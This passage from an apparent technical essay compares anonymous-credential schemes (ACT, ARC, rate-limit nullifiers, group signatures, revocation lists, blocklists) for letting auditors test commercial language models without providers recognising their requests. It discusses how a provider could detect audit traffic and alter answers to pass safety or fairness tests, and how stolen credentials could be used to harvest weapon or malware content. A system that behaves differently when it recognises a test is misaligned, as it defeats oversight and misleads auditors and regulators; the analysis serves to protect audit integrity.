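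An auditor with a large test set needs the high limits that make the repair resource-intensive. It is less clear whether the quantum threat matters to auditors, because someone would have to think it worth using a very scarce quantum computer to learn which old test prompts came from the same credential. But the decision leaves ARC without a standard that providers could adopt, whether or not the reason for it is sound.

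### ACT: a balance the provider cannot see

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a credential that works more like a prepaid card. The provider itself issues the credential. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be public elements of a group.

1. Request. The auditor's software picks a random nullifier k and a blinding factor r, and sends K = h₂ᵏ · h₃ʳ. For every possible k there is some r that would have given the same K, so K does not reveal k to anyone, including the owner of a quantum computer.
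2. Issuance. The provider multiplies K by h₁ᶜ, where c is the number of credits, and by two further public values. It then takes a root that depends on its secret key. The result serves as a MAC on the balance and the nullifier together.
3. Spending. To spend s credits, the software reveals k and s, sends a disguised version of the credential and proves that it is valid. It adds a range proof that the remaining balance, c − s, is not negative. It does not reveal c.
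4. Reissue. The provider checks that nobody has used k before and records it. The commitments in the range proof already contain the remaining balance and a new, hidden nullifier. The provider combines them, applies its secret key again and sends back the result, which the auditor's software turns into a new credential.

An auditor who starts with 1,000 credits and spends 50 this way receives a credential worth 950, and the provider knows only that somebody spent 50. The provider can also return some of the credits. If the auditor puts down 50 credits for a long answer and the model stops early, the provider can give back 30 by multiplying the commitment by h₁³⁰, which raises the hidden balance to 980. Refunds suit language models because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes. The first draft, published in August 2025, did not include them.

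As in the subscription mode that Mao and colleagues propose, the auditor has to wait for the replacement credential before sending another request. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) presents the wait as an advantage, because two people with copies of one credential cannot both use it. The wait doesn't prevent resale, though. Schlesinger and Katz let users spend zero credits to get a fresh credential with the same balance, and recommend this for passing credits safely to someone else.

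The auditor could lose the entire balance if the connection drops, so Schlesinger and Katz require the provider to keep the reply available for a second attempt. The provider may delete the reply after some time, but has to tell clients when.

The provider can also cancel the credential immediately by refusing to reissue it, which doesn't reveal whose it was. This solves one of the problems with single-use tokens, but gives the provider a lot of power over an audit. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that clients have no cryptographic way to get their credits back. A provider that disliked an auditor's prompt could answer it and then keep the remaining credits. The auditor would notice, but would have to ask the attester or a regulator to intervene.

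ACT also has a visible context label, which might give the month the credits expire. Schlesinger and Katz warn that the label carries over to each new credential. A personal label would therefore link all of an auditor's requests, so everyone with the same kind of credit must have the same label. The amount spent, the time and the sender's network address also remain visible.

ACT's unlinkability would hold against a quantum computer, but its protection against forgery would not. This puts ACT in a better position than ARC after the working group's decision, though the group's notice does not name a successor. The ACT documents of February 2026 were individual drafts that the working group had not adopted, and they were due to expire on 17 August 2026. Schlesinger's presentation to the group, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring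 ACT as a way to limit traffic from AI agents, programs that browse and act on a user's behalf.

### What an audit of 50,000 requests would cost

In October 2025 Cloudflare measured its own implementations of all four designs. The times below are in milliseconds (ms), and the data figures include messages in both directions.

| Design | Issuer's time | Data for issuance | Provider's time per use | Data per use |
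|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA, one token | 2.69 ms | 512 bytes | 0.037 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF, per token in a batch of 1,000 | 0.099 ms | 64 bytes | 0.057 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC, one credential for 1,000 uses | 1.35 ms | 672 bytes | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT, one credential for 1,000 credits | 0.25 ms | 317 bytes | 1.79 ms | 2,008 bytes |

An auditor who wants to send 50,000 requests needs 50,000 blind RSA or VOPRF tokens, or 50 ARC or ACT credentials of the size Cloudflare tested, assuming each request uses one ACT credit. Multiplying the measurements gives the following totals.

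| Design | Issuing | Data for issuance | Checking | Data sent with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 135 seconds | 25.6 MB | 1.9 seconds | 15 MB |
| VOPRF | 5 seconds | 3.2 MB | 2.9 seconds | 4.8 MB |
| ARC | 0.07 seconds | 0.03 MB | 37 seconds | 14.4 MB |
| ACT | 0.01 seconds | 0.02 MB | 89 seconds | 100 MB |

ARC almost eliminates the work of issuing credentials, but the provider needs about 20 times as long to check the requests as with blind RSA. ACT takes longer still, and its messages are much larger, because every request includes a range proof. The ARC figures would also rise if the credential had to hide the use number, since the version Cloudflare tested had no range proof.

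Cloudflare concluded that servers could currently issue and verify tokens with less computation than anonymous credentials. Its own figures support this for VOPRF tokens, which need about 8 seconds in total, but not for blind RSA tokens, which need 136 seconds of server time, compared with 37 for ARC. If a different organisation issues the tokens, however, the provider only has to check them and would still prefer blind RSA.

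These overheads are too small to decide whether an audit is practical. Even ACT takes less than two milliseconds of the provider's time per request, while a language model often needs several seconds to write an answer. Having to wait for each answer before sending the next request matters much more. If each answer takes ten seconds, an auditor with a single ACT credential would need almost six days to send 50,000 requests. With 50 credentials used in parallel, the same audit would take less than three hours.

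### Rate-limit nullifiers: exceeding the limit reveals the key

ARC and ACT reject a repeated use without identifying who was responsible. A rate-limit nullifier adds a penalty. *ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) builds on this idea to let people pay once and then use a language model anonymously. The proposal appeared on a research forum for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum can run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules.

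A user first picks a secret key k, deposits money in a smart contract and publishes a hash of k. The contract adds this hash to a list of members. For each request, the user takes the next ticket number i and computes:

- a secret slope a, by hashing k and i together;
- a number x, by hashing the prompt;
- a number y = k + a × x;
- a nullifier, by hashing a.

The user sends the provider the prompt, x, y, the nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is correct and that k belongs to somebody on the list.

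The values x and y describe one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at k. One point does not reveal the line, because every possible k has a slope that fits, but two points do. Suppose k = 37 and the slope for a ticket is 12. A prompt that hashes to 5 gives y = 97. If the user tries to use the same ticket for a prompt that hashes to 8, the result is y = 133. The provider sees the same nullifier twice and calculates the slope as (133 − 97) / (8 − 5) = 12 and the key as 97 − 12 × 5 = 37. The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime. Anyone who learns k this way can claim the user's deposit, a penalty known as slashing.

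Sending the same prompt again with the same ticket gives the same point, so an auditor can safely retry after a network failure. But software that loses track of its ticket numbers, perhaps because somebody has restored an old backup, could reuse a ticket for a different prompt and reveal the key, k. The loss of anonymity might then matter more than the loss of the deposit. Anyone with k can calculate the slope and nullifier for every ticket number and so identify every request the auditor has sent under that key, including those sent before the mistake. They can also hash k to find the auditor's deposit.

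Honest users may also lose money because of what they ask. Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, the policy stake, which the provider can destroy if a prompt breaks its usage policy. The provider cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing by inventing violations, and the public can see how often it destroys stakes. An auditor who tests safeguards has to send prompts that break the policy, and would risk losing the stake unless the provider agreed to an exemption. The original post doesn't explain how the contract would identify whose stake to destroy, since the nullifier is meant to conceal that.

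Other participants in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion doubted that a scheme built for rate limits can also handle payments. If the provider collects its fees after every ten requests, a dishonest user could send nine requests, deliberately reveal the key and try to claim the deposit before the provider does. One suggested fix is to freeze slashed deposits until the provider has had time to submit its claims.

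### Refunds and fixed price classes

The price of an answer from a language model depends mainly on its length, which the user often cannot predict. Crapis and Buterin therefore charge the maximum price at first and refund the difference. After each answer, the provider signs a refund ticket for the unused amount. The user keeps these tickets private and proves in zero knowledge that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R,

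where i is the ticket number, starting from zero, C is the maximum price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the sum of all refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $5, a user can send 20 requests. If each of them actually costs one cent, the refunds come to $99.80 and allow 19 more. The user can send several requests at once, as long as the deposit and the refunds already received cover the maximum price of them all.

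A commenter who had worked as a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected that refunds could help a provider to connect requests. The provider knows the amount of each refund, the length of the answer and how long the model took to produce it. Similar prompts from one user will produce similar values, which a clustering program might group together. If an auditor sends 2,000 prompts that all ask for a one-word answer, their refunds will be nearly identical and may differ from those of most other users.

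The commenter proposed fixed price classes instead. The user chooses maximum lengths for the prompt and the answer, each from a short list such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (here meaning units of text). Everyone who chooses the same combination pays the same price, and there are no refunds. This also makes the proofs much simpler and removes an opportunity for cheating, because an anonymous user who receives too small a refund cannot complain without giving up anonymity.

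The commenter estimated that users would pay 20 to 40% extra for text they never receive. Another participant estimated that users would overpay by around 100 times without refunds, because they may have to reserve more than $5 for a request that typically costs about a cent. The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how well users can predict the length of an answer. An auditor who asks multiple-choice questions can choose the smallest class and waste little, but one who tests whether a model can complete a long research task may have to pay for the largest class every time. Even then, an answer that reaches the maximum would break off and might be wrongly counted as a failure.

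However, price classes hide only what the bill would reveal. A provider that runs the model itself sees the full prompt and answer and knows their real length, so the refund amount adds little to what it already knows. Response times and cached text may give it further clues. Price classes would help more if a separate company handled the billing and never saw the prompts.

Crapis and Buterin preferred to keep refunds and proposed a second version, in which the provider adds each refund to an encrypted running total and signs the result, so the user no longer has to store a growing number of refund tickets. But the same commenter noticed that the user sent the encrypted total back with the next request. The provider could not read the total, but could recognise it as the exact value it had last signed. In a simulation, the commenter used this to reconstruct each user's complete series of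 requests. Crapis and Buterin then added a step that changes how the encrypted total looks before every request. They also removed parallel requests from this version until they had considered the trade-offs further.

The mistake is similar to showing the remaining balance on an ordinary prepaid card. ACT avoids it by disguising the credential and hiding the balance every time, which requires a larger proof.

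### The trail left by the payment

A payment may be easy to trace even when the requests it funds are anonymous. In Crapis and Buterin's design, the deposit appears on a public ledger, and it may lead to a name because exchanges that sell digital currency often check their customers' identities. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people tend to start using an AI service within minutes of paying. If a university group deposits $100 at noon and requests begin at 12:05, the provider may guess who sent them. The requests do not show which deposit they belong to, so the guess is most reliable when few other people have paid recently. The participant suggested a shielded deposit, which uses a zero-knowledge proof to hide the amount and the link between the payer and the published hash of the key.

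Blind-signature tokens and ACT do not need a blockchain, but a customer who buys them from the provider by credit card still reveals a name. The provider would know that a certain research group had bought 50,000 credits, even if it could not tell which requests used them. If only one customer had bought that many, and somebody then sent 50,000 requests in a week, the provider could fairly easily infer who had sent them. The free credits in today's researcher programmes would have the same drawback.

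Auditors can make the trail less useful by buying credits in common sizes, well before the audit, and spending them over a longer period. A regulator or university could also buy a large supply and distribute it, which would hide each group's name and budget. But if the provider sold that supply under a key or context label reserved for auditors, it would still recognise every request as an auditor's.

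| Design | Parallel use | Variable cost | Cancelling a credential | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | Yes, one token per request | No, unless a request can take several tokens | Only by withdrawing a key that other users share | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| VOPRF tokens | Yes, one token per request | No, unless a request can take several tokens | Only by withdrawing a key that other users share | Holders of the issuer's secret key |
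| ARC | Yes, up to N uses per provider | No, every use counts the same | Not without an additional token | Holders of the issuer's secret key |
| ACT | No, one request at a time per credential | Yes, the provider returns unused credits | The provider refuses to reissue it | The provider, which is also the issuer |
| Rate-limit nullifiers with refund tickets | Yes, as far as the deposit and refunds allow | Yes, through refunds | Reusing a ticket reveals the key | Anyone with the public list of members and the provider's public key |
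| Rate-limit nullifiers with price classes | Yes, as far as the deposit allows | Roughly, by class | Reusing a ticket reveals the key | Anyone with the public list of members |

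## Group signatures, revocation and misuse by auditors

Blind tokens and ARC and ACT credentials provide no cryptographic way to identify someone who misuses them. A rate-limit nullifier exposes only users who exceed their limit. With a group signature, a designated authority can identify the signer of any request afterwards, but nobody else can. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991.

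In a group signature scheme, any member of the group can sign a message. Anyone with the group's public key can check that a member signed it, but cannot tell which one. An authority called the opener can recover the signer's identity with a secret key. In an auditing scheme, the members would be approved auditors, whose software would sign each prompt and send the signature with it.

### Joining, signing, verifying and opening

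*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) describes an efficient scheme. We can illustrate it with the earlier toy group, the powers of 3 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps.

1. Joining. The issuer has a secret key γ, here 4. For each new auditor it picks a random number x and computes A, the (γ + x)-th root of 3. If x = 3, A is the seventh root, which is 6, because 6⁷ leaves a remainder of 3. The pair (6, 3) is this auditor's signing key. A second auditor with x = 5 gets the ninth root, 13. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can make a new pair without knowing γ.
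2. Signing. The auditor's software encrypts A so that only the opener can read it. The opener's public key is (4, 9, 16) and its secret key is (2, 3), because 4² and 9³ both leave a remainder of 16. The software picks two random numbers, say 4 and 5, and computes 4⁴ ≡ 3, 9⁵ ≡ 8 and 6 × 16⁴⁺⁵ ≡ 2. The signature consists of (3, 8, 2) and a zero-knowledge proof that these numbers hide a valid A whose x the signer knows. The software hashes the prompt into the proof, so nobody can attach the signature to another prompt.
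3. Verifying. The provider checks the proof with the group's public key.
4. Opening. The opener computes 3² × 8³ ≡ 8 and divides 2 by 8. The result is 6, and the issuer's membership list shows which auditor that is.

If the same auditor signs another prompt with the random numbers 2 and 1, the encrypted part becomes (16, 9, 12). The provider cannot link it to (3, 8, 2), but the opener gets 6 from both.

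The provider needs no secret key to check the proof, unlike with ARC and ACT, because the scheme uses a pairing, a function that takes two group elements and multiplies their hidden exponents. In the example, A is 3⁸, and the public key includes 3⁴, so anyone who knows x = 3 can form 3⁷. The pairing multiplies the exponents 8 and 7 to get 56, which counts as 1 in this group. Only a valid pair of A and x passes this test, and the proof shows, without revealing either value, that the pair passes. Real pairings need special elliptic curves, so the toy group is only an illustration.

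The signatures are 192 bytes long and about as secure as 1,024-bit RSA, which is too weak by today's standards, so a modern version would need longer ones. The scheme also doesn't limit how many prompts an auditor can sign with one key, so the provider would have to add something like ARC's tags to count them. Quantum computers are a worse threat here than with ARC, where they could only connect requests. A large quantum computer could calculate the opening key from the public key, and its owner could then open every signature that a provider had stored.

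### What anonymity and traceability mean

*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) replaced a long list of informal requirements with two precise ones, each defined as a game.

In the game for full anonymity, the attacker receives every member's signing key, then chooses a message and two of the members. A coin toss decides which of the two signs the message, and the attacker has to guess the signer from the signature. The attacker may also ask the opener to open any other signature. A scheme is fully anonymous if no feasible strategy lets the attacker guess right noticeably more than half the time.

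In the full traceability game, the attacker can obtain the signing keys of any number of members and also learns the opening key. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature that the opener cannot open, or one that opens to a member whose key the attacker did not obtain and who never signed that message. A scheme is fully traceable if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

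The first property also guarantees unlinkability. If a provider could tell that two signatures came from the same auditor, an attacker with all the signing keys could use the same method to win the anonymity game. The attacker would sign something with each of the two keys and check which result matched the signature it had to identify. Bellare and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property. The second property prevents outsiders from forging signatures and auditors from framing each other.

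Boneh and colleagues prove a slightly weaker form of anonymity, in which the attacker cannot ask the opener to identify who made a signature. They consider this reasonable because the operators of a real system would probably control access to the opener carefully. An auditing scheme that relied on their proof would therefore have to prevent providers from submitting signatures to the opener whenever they liked.

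The traceability game assumes that the attacker does not have the issuer's key. A dishonest issuer can invent members whose signatures cannot be traced to anyone. In the basic scheme, the issuer also knows every auditor's signing key, so it could send forbidden prompts in the name of an auditor it wanted to discredit. Boneh and colleagues sketch a remedy in which each auditor contributes a secret number to the key when joining, so the issuer never knows the whole key.

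The opener might also be dishonest and accuse the wrong person. Bellare and colleagues suggest that it should accompany each name with a proof that anyone can check. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) extended the definitions to groups that people can join later. But such a proof may not be enough. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) constructs a scheme that satisfies definitions of this kind, yet lets a dishonest opener produce valid signatures that do not belong to anyone who has joined. Krenn and colleagues built the scheme to expose a gap in the definitions, so practical schemes may not have the same flaw. Auditors who might face an accusation should still ask whether their scheme meets the extra conditions that the paper proposes. One of these ensures that an opening is not accepted if it names someone the issuer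 never admitted.

### How group signatures differ from blind tokens

With group signatures, every request carries the signer's identity in encrypted form. Anyone who obtains the opening key can read it, perhaps years later, if the provider has kept the signatures. Blind tokens avoid this risk because no one has a record linking an auditor to a request, so no court order or burglary can recover the link. A group signature scheme could reduce the risk by using a new opening key every few months and destroying the old one once the time for complaints has passed.

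A valid signature from a group made up only of auditors marks the request as a test, just as a token reserved for auditors does. Boneh and colleagues had much broader groups in mind, such as all cars in a safety system where each car broadcasts signed messages about its speed and position. The equivalent here would be a group of all the provider's customers, but membership would no longer prove a right to any privilege.

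### What a provider might reasonably fear

Privileges for anonymous users can do harm even if every approved auditor is honest. A signing key is a small file that someone can steal, copy or sell. If the key protects its holder from suspension, people who want to misuse the model will pay for it.

Such a person might harvest dangerous outputs, for instance by asking hundreds of questions about how to make a weapon and combining the answers. If auditors' requests were exempt from logging, the provider would have little to give investigators. Others might want to copy the model by collecting its answers and training a cheaper model on them. At 1,000 words per answer, 50,000 requests would produce 50 million words of training text. Providers can look for such copying in the volume and pattern of an account's requests, but if requests are unlinkable, they cannot tell which ones came from the same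 auditor.

Honest red teaming and large statistical audits can look much like abuse, so a provider can't assume that such traffic is abusive. Either it has to trust the vetting of auditors, or there has to be a way to act against an auditor later.

### Opening by one authority or several

The provider's most direct response to a suspicious prompt is to send it and its signature to the opener. If the opener agrees that the prompt amounts to misuse, it identifies the signer. The opener need not tell the provider the name. It could report only that, for example, 200 signatures came from the same member, or it could pass the name to a regulator. The drawback is that all auditors, including those who have done nothing wrong, depend on the opener's judgement and security.

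Threshold opening divides this power. Suppose a regulator and an association of universities must both agree before anyone can open a signature. The regulator holds a random share of the secret key (2, 3), say (7, 9), and the association holds (6, 5). The shares add up to (13, 14), which is equivalent to (2, 3) in the toy group. To open (3, 8, 2), the regulator computes 3⁷ × 8⁹ ≡ 18 and the association computes 3⁶ × 8⁵ ≡ 3. Multiplying these gives 54 ≡ 8, the same number a single opener would compute, and dividing 2 by 8 gives 6. The two bodies can open the signature only together, and they do so without revealing their shares.

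The key can also be split among three bodies so that any two can recover it. Each body receives one point on a secret line, and two points reveal the key, as with rate-limit nullifiers. The scheme would still work if one body lost its share, but two dishonest bodies could identify every auditor. Threshold opening also takes longer, because several organisations have to examine the evidence while the misuse may be continuing.

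Another option is message-dependent opening, which Hanaoka (2017) describes as identifying only those who have signed "problematic messages". The opener needs its own key and a message-specific key from another authority. If that authority releases the key for one forbidden prompt, the opener can identify who signed that prompt but cannot open signatures on any others. Hanaoka's scheme, which builds on one by Boneh and colleagues, is the first of this kind to set no limit on the number of problematic messages. Message-dependent opening would suit a short list of fixed prompts better than ordinary misuse, because each rewording of a question creates a different message.

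### Revocation lists

Opening a signature does not stop its signer from signing more messages. To prevent that, the scheme has to revoke the signer's key, ideally without changing anything else. The cryptographers Bresson and Stern set the goal that revocation should stop a cheating member from signing in future without weakening the security of past signatures. Existing methods meet this goal to different degrees.

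In Boneh and colleagues' method, an authority publishes the revoked signing key, and everyone uses it to update the group. Suppose the authority revokes the auditor with the key (6, 3). The group's base number changes from 3 to 6, so each remaining auditor now needs a root of 6. The auditor with the key (13, 5) divides 6 by 13, which gives 4, and then takes the square root, because the second numbers in the two keys differ by 5 − 3 = 2. The result, 2, is the root this auditor needs, because 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 6. The revoked auditor would have to take a root of degree 3 − 3 = 0, which is impossible.

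Past requests remain anonymous to the provider, because the proof of anonymity holds even if attackers know every signing key. But all auditors have to update their keys whenever the authority revokes someone. The revocation list also has to reach all providers at the same time, because anyone who reads it can use the published key with a provider that has not updated.

*Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation*, by Boneh and Shacham, avoids the first problem by sending revocation messages only to verifiers. The provider receives a short revocation token and tests every incoming signature against it. But the provider can run the same test on signatures it stored earlier. Nakanishi and Funabiki point out in *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps* that this makes all of a revoked member's signatures linkable, including those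 from before the revocation. They consider this undesirable in most cases, for instance when a member leaves voluntarily or has their key stolen.

Nakanishi and Funabiki divide time into intervals and give each member a different revocation token for each one. If the intervals are months and the authority revokes an auditor in October, the provider receives the tokens for October and later. It can then link all the auditor's requests from October, including those made before the revocation, but not those from September. Shorter intervals expose fewer requests from before the revocation but require more tokens. The signatures grow to 362 bytes, and the provider has to compute an extra pairing for each revoked member every time it checks a request.

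The protection can also fail if someone steals an auditor's signing key, because the secret number in the key is enough to calculate the tokens for every interval, including past ones. If the thief passed the key to the provider, the provider could recognise the auditor's old requests. The group manager can also trace any member, because it holds every member's tokens and can test a signature against each of them.

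### Blocking someone without knowing who it is

Anonymous blocklisting does not need an opener, the party that can identify signers in a group signature scheme. Each auditor has a secret number k that the issuer has certified. With each request, the auditor's software sends a random group element b and the tag bᵏ, and proves in zero knowledge that it used a certified k. Suppose an auditor with k = 4 sends a forbidden prompt with b = 9, working modulo 23. The tag is 9⁴ ≡ 6, and the provider puts (9, 6) on its blocklist. From then on, every auditor has to prove that 9 raised to their own secret is not 6. An auditor with k = 5 can do this because 9⁵ ≡ 8, but the offender cannot.

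Nobody learns the offender's name, and earlier requests stay unlinkable. But every request needs a separate proof for each entry on the blocklist, so the list has to stay fairly short. The provider also decides alone whom to block, so it could exclude auditors who asked embarrassing questions. Those auditors would have to identify themselves to an outside body to complain.

Short expiry dates also limit the damage without singling anyone out, but auditors must contact the issuer more often. *Server-Aided Anonymous Credentials* (Chairattana-Apirom, Harding and colleagues, 2025) notes that users who return for new single-use credentials whenever they run out reveal how quickly they use them. Auditors can avoid this if they all collect the same number on the same day, whether or not they need them.

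An ACT provider can refuse to reissue a credential without knowing whose it is. But an issuer that renews credentials by name has to identify the auditor responsible for the misuse, and if the credentials are unlinkable, it can learn this only from an opener or the auditor.

### Two views on how much control to keep

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) argue for giving up most of these controls. Their early draft, from April 2026, would let bots prove to websites that they meet certain conditions. An attester checks the bot's operator, and the website learns only which attester did so. The draft relies on ARC to limit the number of requests, so it would need a replacement for ARC now that the IETF working group has abandoned ARC's issuance protocol.

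Rescorla and Barnes argue that controls which depend on knowing who the abuser is are "incompatible with anonymous authentication". Their system therefore has no blocklist for individual bots and no way to audit a bot's behaviour. Instead, the attester must vet bots beforehand, and the rate limit limits the damage from later misuse. They acknowledge that patterns of misuse are harder to detect, and that bots can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap and lax.

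Anonymity and revocation are not strictly incompatible, since group signatures and anonymous blocklists can exclude an abuser without revealing their name to the website. But these methods either let some party recognise a chosen auditor's requests or require all other auditors to prove that they aren't blocked each time they authenticate. Relying on vetting also makes more sense for audits than for bots in general, because a regulator can examine 40 research groups far more thoroughly than an attester can examine thousands of bot operators. Vetting offers less protection against credential theft, for which a low usage limit and an early expiry date are more useful.

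In their draft, Rescorla and Barnes also list giving bots different content from humans among the things their system supports. Websites may want this feature, but it is a danger for auditors, because an API provider that recognises their credentials could give them different answers from other users.

LLM-Tor, a service that passes anonymous requests to commercial language models, keeps more control. Its users pay with blind RSA tokens, which they redeem over Tor. Each request also includes two long-lived abuse tokens, one that the service issues once per account and another that it issues every month. The service signs both blindly, so it doesn't know whose they are, but they act as a pseudonym because the user sends them with every request. The operator can block an abusive pseudonym without learning whose it is.

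This compromise gives up too much for auditors, because all of an auditor's requests are linked. If one contains a recognisable test question, the operator knows the rest are probably tests too. Replacing the monthly token does not help, because the permanent one stays the same. A scheme with only the monthly token would limit the link to one month. Blocking a pseudonym may not achieve much either, since the operator cannot tell which account it belongs to, and the abuser could open another account.

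### A case of 500 prohibited requests

Suppose a university group audits a model in March and June using one credential, or tokens it collected in one batch. In October someone uses the same access to send 500 requests for working malware. The provider's classifier flags them. What can happen next depends on the design:

| Design | Who can stop further requests | Who can name the holder | Earlier audits |
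|---|---|---|---|
| Blind tokens | The issuer, by withdrawing a key that others share | Nobody | Stay unlinkable |
| ACT | The provider, by refusing to reissue the credential | Nobody | Stay unlinkable |
| Group signature with the list of Boneh and colleagues | A revocation authority, once it knows which key to revoke | The opener, or several bodies together | Stay unlinkable for the provider, but the opener can identify them |
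| Group signature with the list of Boneh and Shacham | The group manager and the provider | The group manager | The provider can link any it has stored |
| Group signature with the monthly tokens of Nakanishi and Funabiki | The group manager and the provider | The group manager | March and June stay unlinkable for the provider, but the group manager can trace them |
| Anonymous blocklist | The provider | Nobody | Stay unlinkable |
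| Abuse tokens as in LLM-Tor | The service that checks the tokens | Nobody | Already linked to each other and to the 500 requests |

In every design, the provider can immediately refuse to answer a flagged prompt. This does not reduce auditors' anonymity, but it would also block honest red-teaming groups whose work requires such prompts.

With group signatures, the provider initially can't tell whether 500 flagged requests came from one person or from several auditors doing their jobs. If an opener finds that all 500 signatures came from one key, and the audit plan the group submitted does not mention malware, there is a good case for revoking that key. The anonymous blocklist and ACT don't need this investigation. If the classifier flags requests immediately, they can stop the sender after the first request instead of the five-hundredth, but they would also stop an honest auditor after the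 first forbidden prompt.

An exemption from logging makes misuse much harder to investigate. In the scheme by Boneh and colleagues, the opener needs both the signature and the prompt because it first checks that the two match, so a provider that has kept neither has nothing to submit. The provider could keep the signature and have the auditor sign a hash of the prompt, but the opener would then have to trust the classifier's result without reading the prompt. If the provider may keep flagged prompts in full, a group that tests safeguards loses most of its exemption.

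Even a successful opening only shows whose key signed the requests. The university group may reply that someone stole the key, and the signatures cannot prove or disprove this. It makes sense to revoke the key either way, but deciding whether to penalize the group would require other evidence, such as signs of a break-in. If the group notices the theft first, it can report the key itself, and nobody has to open any signatures. With Boneh and Shacham's revocation list, however, the group's own March and June audits would still become linkable.

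## What using a higher rate limit or a logging exemption reveals

A token reserved for auditors hides which auditor sent a request but still marks the request as a test. Strict vetting makes this problem worse because fewer non-auditors hold tokens, so a token more reliably indicates a test.

Davidson and colleagues recognise a general form of this risk in Privacy Pass. A website can use tokens to separate visitors who can pass an attester's check from those who cannot, and treat the two groups differently. The obvious remedy for auditors is to give non-auditors the same privilege. How well this works depends on the privilege and on how many non-auditors use it.

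### The chance that a request is a test

Suppose 100,000 requests a month use a privilege, and auditors send 2,000 of them. If the provider sees nothing else that sets the auditors apart, each of these requests has a 2% chance of being a test. If only auditors have the privilege, the chance is 100%.

If auditors send a requests and other customers send c, the chance that a given request came from an auditor is a / (a + c). This chance stays at or below p only if the other customers send at least a × (1 − p) / p requests.

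| Auditors' requests | Other customers' requests | Chance that a request is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 98,000 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 2,450,000 | 2% |

An auditor whose small audit is well hidden among a class of customers may not be hidden as well during a large audit. The calculation also assumes that auditors spread their requests over the month the way other customers do.

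Davidson and colleagues measure anonymity by the number of clients, and contrast a set of two with a set of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. This number determines how well one auditor can hide among others, but the effectiveness of a defeat device depends on the share of requests that are tests. A single bank that sent 98,000 requests would nominally reduce the chance that a given request is a test to 2%. But if the provider could recognise the bank's traffic, it could set those requests aside, leaving the auditor's. The other requests therefore have to come from many customers with varied work.

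An expiry date or other visible label changes the chance that a request is a test only if auditors and customers carry it in different proportions. Suppose half of the 2,000 tests have some visible feature, such as a particular prompt wording, that only 1% of customers' requests share. The provider will find it in 1,000 tests and 980 other requests, so any request with that feature has a slightly better than even chance of being a test.

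### What it would cost to alter answers for everyone

With an auditor-only token, the provider can alter the auditors' 2,000 answers without affecting anyone else. In the shared class, it has to alter all 100,000 answers to be sure of reaching every test, and 98,000 of those go to paying customers. If it altered a random tenth instead, it would reach only about a tenth of the tests.

If a more careful setting adds two cents of computing to each answer, the provider would pay $40 a month to deceive only the auditors, or $2,000 a month to use that setting for the whole class. A large AI company could easily afford either amount.

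The effect on customers is a better deterrent. A provider that wants to pass a safety test might make the model more cautious, and the cautious setting might wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests, which would make about 2,940 customer requests fail every month. The provider would have to accept this indefinitely, because it doesn't know when the next audit will be. Customers who also have an ordinary account could notice the difference and complain, or move to a competitor.

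A provider could make changes that customers would like, such as giving a better model to everyone who shares the auditor's privilege. The auditor's results would then be accurate for that group but not for anyone outside it. If the group is small, the auditor therefore has to be careful about applying the results to other customers.

The provider can also reduce the drawbacks of special treatment by altering only certain kinds of answers. In an example by Godinot and colleagues, changing two answers out of 400 was enough to hide a small unfairness. Auditors looking for unfairness often send pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a person's sex. If ordinary customers rarely send such pairs, a provider could treat the pairs specially for everyone who shares the privilege, and hardly anyone but the auditors would be affected. Sharing a privilege therefore protects auditors best when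 some of the other customers ask similar questions.

### A higher rate limit as extra ordinary tokens

A provider can grant an auditor a higher limit without marking any request. For example, every customer who uses tokens might be able to collect 5,000 a month, while the attester lets an approved auditor collect 50,000. The issuer signs all the tokens with the same key and expiry date, and adds no label showing what they are for. The provider can check that a token is valid, but cannot see how many others the sender has.

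With ARC, a multi-use credential, the provider has to know the limit to check that a use number is below it, so a credential with an unusually high limit would stand out. To avoid this, the issuer could give the auditor 50 ordinary credentials for 1,000 uses each. ACT, which is also multi-use, hides the balance during spending, although the provider would know that it had issued a large balance to somebody.

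A supply of tokens limits the total number of requests, whereas today's rate limits mostly apply to each minute. The provider could approximate a per-minute limit by making tokens valid for only one hour. An ordinary customer might receive 100 tokens for that hour and an auditor 1,000. But auditors would then be hidden only among the customers active in the same hour. It would be simpler to let tokens work at any time in the month and reject some requests made with tokens, from auditors and customers alike, when the servers are overloaded. Requests of different lengths are easy to handle if everyone attaches one token for each fixed amount of text.

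All this helps only if many customers pay with the same tokens. If a provider introduced tokens just for audits, even an unlabelled token would be a reliable sign of an auditor. To keep a 50,000-request audit at 2% of the requests paid for with tokens, other customers would have to pay for 2.45 million requests a month with them, which could be 4,900 customers sending 500 each.

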